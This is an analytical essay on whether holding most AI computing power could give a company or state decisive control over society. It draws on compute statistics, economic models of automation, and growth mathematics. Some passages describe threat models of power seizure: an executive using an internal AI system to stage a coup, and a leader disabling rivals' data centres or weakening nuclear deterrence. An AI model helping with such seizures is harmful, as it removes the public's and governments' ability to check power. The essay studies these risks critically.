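# Would concentrated computing power give one actor decisive power over society?

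## The claim and what it assumes

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised computer chips that few firms can make and few organisations can afford by the hundred thousand. Researchers in AI governance therefore ask whether a company or state that held most of these chips would gain power that competitors, courts, voters and other states could no longer check. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposed ways for governments to steer AI through its hardware, and listed the concentration of power among the risks of doing so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and describes an oligopoly of five companies that already controls the leading models. Whether such control could become decisive power is a separate question, and the answer depends on a few technical terms.

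### Compute, training and inference

Compute is short for computational resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses the word for the chips, the software that runs on them and the data centres that house them. It can also mean the number of calculations a processor performs per second, which is usually what people have in mind when they compare one holder of compute with another.

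The technical inputs to AI are compute, data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues single out compute because the other two, like finished models, are easy to copy, and any number of people can use them at once. Chips are physical objects in particular buildings, so inspectors can count them and owners can keep other people away from them.

Developers make an AI model by training it. In the longest stage of training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it captures the patterns in the examples. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model to do work. For example, when someone asks for help with a trip, the model uses what it has learned about geography, transport and food to write an itinerary.

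Generating one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for a training run, but the answers add up. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute went to inference, which means running trained models. The split can differ for a single large developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. The same kinds of chip can do both, so a developer that has finished training a model can switch much of its compute to running copies of it.

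Chips differ in speed, which makes a bare count of them misleading. Epoch AI therefore converts each fleet into H100-equivalents, after the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. The conversion in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) is a single multiplication:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

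Both speeds refer to operations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. For chips that don't support this format, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

A developer with one million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and the world's cumulative stock has passed 15 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. These figures are based on the chips' peak speed and leave out their memory, the connections between them and the time they sit idle, so two actors with equal totals may get quite different amounts of work from them.

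### Owners, users and gatekeepers

A cloud company such as Amazon is the usual example of an owner. Amazon buys chips, installs them in its data centres and rents out time on them. Its customers include Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is one of the frontier developers, the organisations that build the most capable AI of their time. Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very little of that hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented compute to the company that owns the chips, and on that basis most of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

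A gatekeeper can deny others access to chips without owning or using any itself. In October 2022 the US government prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and it updated the rules a year later. Under such export controls, a seller needs the state's permission to send a restricted chip abroad. Nvidia and AMD designed other chips to stay within the limits, and most of those went to Chinese companies. Suppliers can also be gatekeepers. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 90 percent of leading-edge logic chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

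One firm can fill several of these roles. Google owns chips and uses some of them for search and advertising. It gives others to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, and rents some to outside customers, including Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind.

"Holding most of the compute" can mean owning the chips, leasing them, or controlling their export. An owner that has leased out its chips cannot use them for its own AI while it honours the leases. A tenant may lose access if the owner declines to renew the lease. A state that licenses exports can hold back a foreign rival and still lack the chips or engineers to build a frontier system of its own.

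### Grades of power

An actor has decisive power when the rest of society can neither check how it uses that power nor take the power back. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme form a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination".

The definition concerns what a holder could do, even if it never does it, which makes real cases hard to judge. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the book, one participant suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb and chose not to use it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have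 crippled it. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, a small group inside the country would have found that hard.

Whether a technology gives its holder a decisive advantage also depends on the period. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, and domination may require more than the ability to destroy, since the holder may also have to be safe from later attacks. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter test, in which the holder needs effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. Nuclear weapons make that test hard to meet. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI would give one state a decisive military advantage only if it could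 undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a looser term, "major strategic advantage", for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. The term is defined by the harm an actor could do, so an actor might have a major strategic advantage and still be unable to govern anyone.

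Below world domination there are at least three weaker grades of control.

- **Market dominance.** IAPS puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent. A firm in that position has great influence over prices and over who gets served first, but a government can still tax it, regulate it or break it up.
- **Leverage over a government.** Here the firm does not rule, but it can bend the rules that bind it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes companies or countries that use a temporary lead to shape national and international regulation and so make the lead permanent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) raises the possibility of corporate influence strong enough to drown out the voices of citizens.
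- **Control of a state.** *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) sketches a hypothetical case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their firm's next AI system and use it to consolidate power. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may refuse or talk. A coup with AI systems in their place might need only a handful of people.

A government that holds most of the compute starts from a different position because it already controls a state. The danger at home is that AI could let it rule without the officials and soldiers whose cooperation it now needs. Its lead over other states might also become decisive in Bostrom's sense.

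### The chain of five links

The claim that a computing lead becomes decisive power combines five smaller claims, each of which presupposes the ones before it:

1. One actor holds most of the compute.
2. That compute yields AI that others lack.
3. The AI can do enough work.
4. The work turns into economic, military or political power.
5. Rivals and governments cannot undo the lead.

The overall claim can be much less likely than any of the five claims it depends on. If, for illustration, each has an 80 percent chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 95 percent each, it is 77 percent. Weaker grades of power require fewer assumptions. Nvidia's market dominance does not depend on having AI that others lack, and a state can use the threat of withholding chips as leverage before AI has done any work.

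The later steps may also strengthen the earlier ones. Profits buy more chips, and AI that can do AI research may widen the lead that produced it. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) find this second idea at the centre of what they call the dominance doctrine. This is the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. The chain above starts instead with whoever holds the chips, who need not be the first to build such AI.

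Each link needs its own kind of evidence. Data on chip sales, ownership and use help show whether one actor holds most of the compute. These data are better than those on most other inputs to AI, because chips can be counted and their makers report revenue, but they are still estimates. For example, Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

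Comparisons between models show whether more compute yields AI that others lack. IAPS points to a correlation between training compute and capability that has held for over a decade. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 model of late 2024 matched GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, which suggests that a lead may not last. Followers can also use distillation, which trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. However, followers can't distill a model if they can't obtain its outputs, and a developer can withhold these by keeping its best system for itself or a chosen few instead of selling or publishing it. Records of what developers have withheld, and for how long, are therefore also evidence on this question.

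How much work the AI can do depends partly on how many copies can run at once, which is the compute set aside for inference divided by the compute each copy needs. It also depends on which jobs the system can complete, how fast, and with how much human help. These have to be tested, since extra copies are of little use for a job the system fails at.

The step from AI doing the work to one actor holding power has the least evidence, and much of the writing on it is conjecture. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves the main points as open research questions: whether cyberattacks would be sufficient, whether persuasion and propaganda could be enough without force, and whether replacing human workers with AI could bring an economic advantage that converts into stable control. Many experts expect AI to take over a large share of human tasks but deny that it will produce military technology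 that would let one actor prevail over all others, a view Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one reason for such doubts, which is that weapons have to be manufactured and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. The relevant evidence comes from the history of earlier holders of scarce technology and from the recorded uses of AI systems that their developers withheld from the public.

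Cases of refused access, seizure, theft and catching up may show whether others can undo a lead. *Against racing to AGI* argues that well-resourced competitors could steal a leading model's weights, but would need the skill to use and improve the model. They would also need chips, so theft would close a gap in quality sooner than a gap in the number of copies each side can run. Governments can also confiscate a firm's assets by force. In the 2014 reading group, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to lose many of its productive assets this way than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. His point concerns firms, and the data centres of a nuclear-armed state would be harder to confiscate.

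### Two opposing arguments

Two arguments about scarce AI systems part ways over how much work such systems will do and how much power that work will bring.

The priority-task argument holds that the owner of a scarce, hoarded AI system will reserve it for a few very valuable tasks. Most of society would stay as it was, because using the chips for ordinary work would mean giving up more valuable uses. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives an early form of this argument.

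According to the opposing argument, an actor needs to do only a few well-chosen tasks to gain power over everyone else. In another version of the argument, AI workers stop being scarce because the same hardware can run enough of them at once to do ordinary work too.

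## The argument that scarce machines go to priority tasks

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know when computers would be fast enough to match a human brain. In his 1998 paper, he measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS to match it. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and so estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS.

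The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of 100 of that estimate. Moravec expected their successors to pass it within a decade, but he didn't expect anyone to use them as artificial people. A supercomputer was rare and worth about twenty million dollars. Millions of people could already do human work, while physicists and mathematicians had urgent problems that only supercomputers could solve. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, perhaps when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. On this reasoning, AI as capable as a person could be technically possible for ten years or more before it changed ordinary work.

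### Ten researchers with supercomputers

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether progress in AI depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful computer any researcher had. Hanson reasoned that if it depended on the typical computer, funders could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for supercomputers, most of which had gone to nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreakers. Ten days later, Moravec built a small model of Hanson's suggestion.

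In Moravec's model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a standard workstation. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. A workstation at the same price therefore has to become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings. Moravec then reduced the number of researchers in the model and gave the remaining ones bigger machines.

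| Researchers | Yearly cost of each one's computer | Power relative to a workstation | Year in which AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 100 | 14 |

Computing costs $100 million a year in every row. A machine 100 times as powerful reaches the goal about 6.6 doublings sooner (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6), in year 14 instead of year 20.

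The first AI under the supercomputer plan would cost $10 million a year to run, a hundred times a researcher's salary. Moravec thought few applications would be valuable enough to justify that expense, so the general public might have to wait several more years. With prices halving annually, the cost would fall to $100,000 only in about year 20, when the workstation plan would have produced AI anyway. The supercomputer plan would therefore give its funders a lead of about six years.

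Moravec himself doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years. Hanson called the model a start and asked for a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers would complete with given machines. He pointed out that without some penalty for crowding, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough and then hire millions of researchers at once.

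Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, roughly estimated the brain's computing power at 10 billion MIPS. In Moravec's model, that figure would delay every date by about seven years but would not change which tasks came first.

The model goes only as far as the price of the machine and does not cover which applications would be worth $10 million a year, or whether any of them would give the machine's owner power over other people.

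### The rule and an example

Moravec's reasoning applies to any machine that has more possible uses than it can serve. The opportunity cost of compute is the value of the best other use to which the same chips could be put. An owner who wants the most value from the chips will give them to a task only if:

value added by the task per unit of compute > opportunity cost per unit of compute

Value added is the gain over the next-best way of doing a task. If a person can do a job for $60,000 a year, an AI that does it equally well adds at most $60,000 a year, however capable it is. Moravec ranked artificial people low because ordinary people were a cheap substitute, and physical simulations high because they had no cheap substitute.

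A hypothetical company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI workers for a year. AI research could use 600 worker-years worth $5 million each, drug discovery 500 worth $2 million each, and office work a million worth $60,000 each. The company meets the demand from AI research first and gives the remaining 400 worker-years to drug discovery, for a total value of $3.8 billion. Office work gets nothing, because moving one AI worker there from drug discovery would gain $60,000 and lose $2 million.

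| Capacity in worker-years | AI research | Drug discovery | Office work | Value of one more worker-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0 | $2 million |
| 1,200 | 600 | 500 | 100 | $60,000 |
| 500,000 | 600 | 500 | 498,900 | $60,000 |

The AI starts doing office work as soon as capacity passes 1,100 worker-years, because the two more valuable uses then need no more capacity. At 500,000 worker-years, it does nearly half of the office work, and the opportunity cost has fallen to $60,000. Office workers in this example avoid competition from AI only while the company has more high-value work than its chips can do. A company with 500,000 AI workers would still use none of them for office work if it had 500,000 worker-years of more valuable research to do.

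*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a general economic model. Owners of a fixed stock of compute can earn extra income because nobody can obtain more of it. In the model, this scarcity rent lasts only as long as people want more work done than the machines can process. A count of chips alone therefore can't show that compute is scarce.

Google is one of the largest owners of AI chips. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) reports that, according to current and former employees, compute there goes mostly to high-priority projects such as improving Gemini, Google's main AI model. Andrew Dai, a Google researcher, noticed that Gemini could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would never get enough compute to work on the problem at the company, so he left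 to pursue it elsewhere.

Google's researchers compete for chips with its search business and with paying cloud customers. Exploratory science often waits, because many small payments from ordinary users can add up to more than a speculative project seems likely to earn. This differs from Moravec's picture, in which the rare machine goes to science and ordinary users wait. But mass-market products don't always get priority. In March 2026 OpenAI abruptly shut its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other uses, the Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported.

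### Hanson's growth model

In September 1998, six months after the exchange, Hanson announced a formal analysis called *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. A version of it, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, treats the priority phase as the first stage of a longer process.

Hanson ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have over computers. While computers are expensive, they take only the jobs they do best relative to people. Wages rise in this phase because a job done better by a machine makes the jobs around it more valuable. As prices fall, computers take jobs in which humans have a larger advantage. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, unless people especially value services from other people.

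He also estimated what the change would do to economic growth. In the simplest version,

growth = (g + αh + γc) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

where g is the growth of general technology (1 percent a year), h is population growth (1.5 percent), and c is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson let prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35 percent. The other letters measure how much each input contributes to output: α is 0.25 for labour, β is 0.5 for capital other than computers, and γ is 0.02 for computers. These values give growth of 4.3 percent a year. When machines can replace workers, labour's 0.25 moves over to computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. Growth then rises to 45 percent, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

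The priority phase could end quickly in this model. Hanson considers a case in which the human advantage is three times as large for the job at the 75th percentile of the ranking as for the one at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, computers go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in four years.

These figures are based on the assumption that computer prices fall steadily. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves as firms gain production experience. In that version, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and growth keeps accelerating. If AI were confined to a few tasks in such an economy, there would be little reason to expect it to stay confined to them.

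### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, has developed the argument furthest. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. An economy can have AGI in this sense and still lack the compute to use it everywhere.

For each kind of work, Restrepo writes:

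amount of work done = human labour + compute assigned ÷ α

Here α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour (unrelated to Hanson's α). It is infinite for work that computers cannot do. Restrepo assumes that every α eventually falls to a finite number and that the total stock of compute, though limited at any moment, grows without bound. In the model, firms compete, and compute and people go wherever they add most to output.

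Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, advancing science, logistics, national security and policing. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows, and its price stays bounded. He suggests that this kind includes the arts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work, and may include academic economics. Both lists are illustrations, and he does not measure how much of today's work is of each kind.

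The model has five main results:

1. **The economy automates all bottleneck work.** If people alone did one such task, it would stay at a fixed size and hold back everything else, so moving compute into it would become more and more worthwhile.
2. **Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.** Enough people may already do it, at low enough wages, that a machine would use more compute than the work is worth.
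3. **Output becomes linear in compute and labour.** If all work is bottleneck work, output equals A × (compute + the compute-equivalent of all workers), where A is what one unit of compute adds to output. The growth of compute then drives the growth of the economy.
4. **Wages converge to the opportunity cost of replacing people.** A worker in automated work earns A times the compute that would replicate the worker's skill. Workers in non-automated supplementary work earn less than that, since otherwise firms would automate it.
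5. **Labour's share of national income falls towards zero.** Wages stop rising while compute keeps growing, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute.

To put numbers on the last three results, suppose one chip adds $20,000 a year to output and doing a clerk's work takes three chips. A clerk's wage then settles at $60,000 a year. A million clerks produce as much as three million chips, so in an economy with three million chips they earn half of all income. With 297 million chips, each clerk still earns $60,000, but the clerks' share of income falls to 1 percent.

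Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents the second result as a prediction that most human work isn't important enough to automate. Restrepo more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. If every kind of work turned out to be a bottleneck, his first result would mean that machines eventually do some of every kind.

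Restrepo also describes how the economy gets there. In what he calls a compute-binding transition, AI can already do a task, but there isn't yet enough compute to automate it. Wages then change gradually, and among the tasks that one kind of worker does, those needing the least compute are automated first. A fairly unimportant task can therefore be automated early if it needs very little compute. In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful, and firms automate each task as soon as someone finds out how, so the workers involved see sudden gains and losses. When Restrepo extends the model to scientific work, research gets priority during the transition, because new knowledge makes all later production more efficient.

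In their published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept the framework but question several assumptions. They think the definition of AGI is stricter than necessary, since growth could continue without limit even if AI could do only a sufficient subset of tasks. They also doubt that doubling compute and labour would double output in practice, because the economy needs materials, such as rare earth minerals, that work alone can't produce.

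A more serious disagreement concerns who benefits. Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot end up with lower total wages than before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they used to. This argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs, and on a competitive market that pays people what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues reply that extreme wealth could give the shareholders of AGI firms overwhelming political power, and that people might then no longer be paid what they add to output.

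Their last objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. They show that annual performance gains for microprocessors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. If further growth becomes expensive, the economy could spend a long time in the transition, or settle at a limited amount of compute. They also cite an analysis that found that, in jobs computer vision can already do, human labour would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

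In Restrepo's model, no dominant owner hoards AI, and competitive markets would send compute to bottleneck work first. The priority-task argument therefore does not depend on hoarding. But the model is little reassurance about power, because waiters and artists could keep their jobs while machines took on most of the work of producing energy, policing and national defence, and nearly all income went to the owners of compute.

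### Comparative advantage and its critics

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) makes a popular version of the argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He starts from comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do what it does best relative to its other options, even if another producer is better at everything.

In his example, an AI running on one unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the AI as a doctor would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medical care, so the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient, for a total of $2,200.

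The example works because compute limits the AI but not the doctor. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that human jobs are possible under such a limit but not guaranteed. Energy is different because both people and data centres need it. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things when motor vehicles arrived, but their stables took up valuable urban land and their upkeep took human time. Smith therefore favours some restriction on data centres so that AI does not take too much of the land and energy people need.

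Critics accept the principle of comparative advantage but dispute what follows from it. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that the principle depends on simplifying assumptions that break down in a world of strong AI. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, nothing in economics ensures a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above subsistence. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that even if people kept a comparative advantage, it might cover only a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

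The dispute is largely about the future price of compute. Smith argues that abundant AI would make society richer, that richer people would demand more AI, and that the opportunity cost of compute would therefore rise without limit. Restrepo's model supports only part of this. In his compute-binding transition, the value of an extra unit falls steadily as compute accumulates and settles at a level above zero. People can still earn something, but their pay doesn't rise with the size of the economy.

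Smith thinks it unlikely that a few AI owners with robot armies would overthrow governments. He expects states to tax the owners or limit their use of energy if people's lives are at stake. Comparative advantage can't show whether states could still do this, because it describes trade between parties who respect each other's property.

### Lasting scarcity

The priority-task argument describes society over the long run only if valuable uses keep growing faster than the supply of compute. Recent prices suggest that compute is scarce now. By spring 2026, the rental price of an H100 had risen about 30 percent since November. In the autumn, the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reported that prices for chips on one-year contracts had risen 60 percent in a year.

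Higher prices could slow automation, as the argument predicts. GeekWire's *The AI white collar displacement debate* describes a note in which economists at Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argue that if many companies automate at once, their demand will drive up the price of computing power and make some human workers the cheaper option again.

The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports, based on conversations with brokers, that some developers may have committed to more servers than they can use. This is weaker evidence than the rise in rental prices, and a few start-ups could have spare servers while other companies face a shortage. Still, scarcity in 2026 has not confined AI to a few urgent tasks. Companies ration access and change its price, but they still sell it to large numbers of customers.

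### An owner who wants something else

The allocation rule can rank tasks by any kind of value, but Moravec, Restrepo and Smith all use economic value. Firms that answer to investors may rank tasks in roughly this way, but a government, or an executive who wants control, may rank them quite differently.

If the owner of the company with 1,000 AI workers moved 300 of them from drug discovery to spying on political opponents, no customer would pay for their work. The company would give up 300 × $2 million, or $600 million, and its total would fall from $3.8 billion to $3.2 billion. An owner who cares only about money would never do this, but one who cares about power might consider $600 million cheap. The opportunity cost therefore deters only owners who want what they would give up more than they want the spying.

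Purely economic motives also explain hoarding poorly. A profit-maximising owner sells AI work if outside customers offer more for it than the owner could earn by keeping it. An owner who turns down such offers probably has another reason, such as security, fear of misuse or an advantage over rivals.

A profitable use of compute can also be harmful. Restrepo lists national security and policing as bottlenecks, so an economy that sent its compute where growth required it would still build machines for coercion early. Most people might see little difference at work while a small number of AI systems changed what the police or army could do.

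### When the priority task is making more compute

AI research was the most valuable use in the invented example, and it is also the use most likely to end the shortage. Better algorithms can let the same chips run more AI workers, and better chip designs can make the next fleet more capable. Thompson and colleagues show that between 2014 and 2023, more efficient algorithms contributed as much to language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, while improvements in hardware efficiency contributed a factor of 45. These figures concern training, so they don't show that each chip could run 22,000 times as many finished models.

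If the company's 600 AI researchers doubled its capacity every year, capacity would grow from 1,000 worker-years to 500,000 in about nine years. But it would pass 1,100, the point at which office work starts to get compute, within about two months. Office work could get compute later if there were further uses worth more than $60,000, or if the owner kept adding to the research programme.

The gains would also belong to the company unless others copied or matched them. It could sell the extra capacity, which would spread AI into ordinary work while the company kept its lead, or it could use the capacity for more research. Research might also produce better AI workers that each need more compute, in which case the number of workers might hardly grow. AI would then take longer to reach ordinary jobs, while rivals without such systems fell further behind.

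## The argument that a computing lead becomes decisive, and the replies

An owner who gives scarce chips only to the most valuable tasks may leave most jobs unchanged and still pull far ahead of everyone else, if those tasks include AI research or running an army. People who expect a lead in AI to become decisive describe two main routes. In the growth route, a small lead widens until the leader can outproduce and outfight its rivals. In the political route, the leader uses AI to replace the people who could stop it by refusing to cooperate.

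### How growth can widen a lead

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the growth route begins with research. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the paper estimates that the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount humans can do. Once AI does a large share of research, technology should advance faster, and some of the advances will improve AI itself. Growth in such a loop can be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

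Suppose two companies follow the same growth curve, one of them a month behind the other. If growth is exponential at rate g per month, then

leader's output ÷ follower's output = e^(gt) ÷ e^(g(t − 1)) = e^g

The time t cancels out, so the ratio never changes. If output doubles every six months, the leader stays 12 percent ahead as long as both keep growing.

A simple example of faster-than-exponential growth is output of 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. The follower gets there a month later, so its output is 1/(T + 1 − t), and

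leader's output ÷ follower's output = (T + 1 − t) ÷ (T − t) = 1 + 1/(T − t)

| Time left before T | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio if output doubled every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1.12 |
| 1 month | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 month (3 days) | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 | 1.12 |

The leader is one month ahead in every row, but that month gives it a growing advantage because output doubles faster as T approaches. The leader's output takes five months to double when T is ten months away, and a day and a half when T is three days away.

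*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a gentler curve, e^(t^n), which never reaches infinity. With n = 2 and a head start of one unit of time, the leader is about 20 times as large as the follower after the follower has grown for one unit, and about 150 times as large after two.

On such a curve, a lead in the amount of compute can be converted into a lead in time. Suppose output is proportional to compute, and six months before T the leader has twice the follower's output. The follower's output then equals the leader's from six months earlier. If that lag stays constant, the ratio of their outputs is 1 + 6/(T − t), with time in months, so a month before T the leader has seven times the follower's output.

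No real economy can reach infinite output, so growth would have to slow before T as energy, materials or good ideas ran short. In the one-month example, suppose the leader stops growing three days before T, at an output of 10, which is eleven times the follower's. The follower keeps growing and reaches 10 a month later. The leader would have had more than twice the follower's output for about eight weeks. To stay ahead, it would have to use those weeks to do something the follower could not reverse, such as disabling the follower's data centres. With ten such followers, the leader would outproduce all of them together for only about three days.

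It is also uncertain whether growth would be faster than exponential. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a $100,000 robot that works five times the hours of an employee paid $50,000 a year. The robot brings in $250,000 a year and costs perhaps $25,000 to run, so it pays for itself in under six months, and an owner who reinvests everything can double the number of robots in that time. But if every robot earns the same return, growth is exponential, and an owner who is a month ahead of a rival keeps the same 12 percent lead. The lead widens only if later robots are cheaper or better than earlier ones. The paper argues that they would be. It also notes that fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week, but doesn't claim that industry would grow that fast.

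A lead can also widen under exponential growth if the two sides grow at different rates. If the American economy had grown half as fast from 1950 to 2020, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian states might outgrow democracies because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. But this could take years and would give other states more warning than a sudden surge.

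### Turning output into control

The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, relies on AI taking over AI research, after which the best AI systems would improve fastest. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive because it might be the difference between roughly human-level systems and far superior ones. They also quote an Anthropic pitch deck, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The deck is good evidence that a leading company was promoting this idea, but it is weak evidence about the race itself because pitch decks are meant to attract investors.

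An actor with a better AI system still has to turn it into something that rivals cannot resist. Proponents of the doctrine expect new weapons, swarms of drones, and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Some also expect AI to improve missile defence. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile, which would weaken nuclear deterrence. The leader could then stop all other AI programmes by using or threatening force. Amadori and colleagues collect these expectations without testing them. They add that it isn't clear whether a state that won such a race could keep its own politics stable.

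The leader may not need weapons at first. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it could buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power generation before others saw their value, or file huge numbers of patents. It could build solar farms on the high seas, where the law is unclear, and later in space. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first actor to build industry in space could eventually have far more energy than all its rivals without attacking any of them. But other states can refuse to recognise such claims, or seize assets on their own territory, so the leader would still need some way to defend what it had acquired.

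### Gradual progress and hoarded ideas

Many researchers expect AI to transform the economy over several years, with many organisations taking part. This looks safer than a sudden leap by one project, because there would always be rivals close behind. Some forecasters nevertheless argue that gradual progress could give one actor a decisive lead. Their argument has three steps:

1. During the industrial era, a technological lead of about 30 years would often have been enough to defeat the rest of the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years.
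2. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast as it did then, a lead of between about four months and three years would be worth as much.
3. Leads of that length already occur in technology, and a project could preserve one by keeping its discoveries secret.

The first step is doubtful because the power a technological lead gives depends on supplies and politics. If the Germany of 1939 had been transported back to 1910, it would have had superior tanks and aircraft but might soon have run out of fuel for them. When the United States went to war in Afghanistan in 2001, many of the serious weapons there dated from the war with the Soviet Union, which had ended in 1989. The United States won the early battles easily but still failed to secure the government it wanted.

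The second and third steps work against each other, because a stock of secret ideas gives a shorter lead when everyone's research speeds up. If a company has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and its rivals discover 10 a month, it is three months ahead. If they begin to discover 100 a month, the same 30 ideas put it only nine days ahead, and it needs 300 to stay three months ahead.

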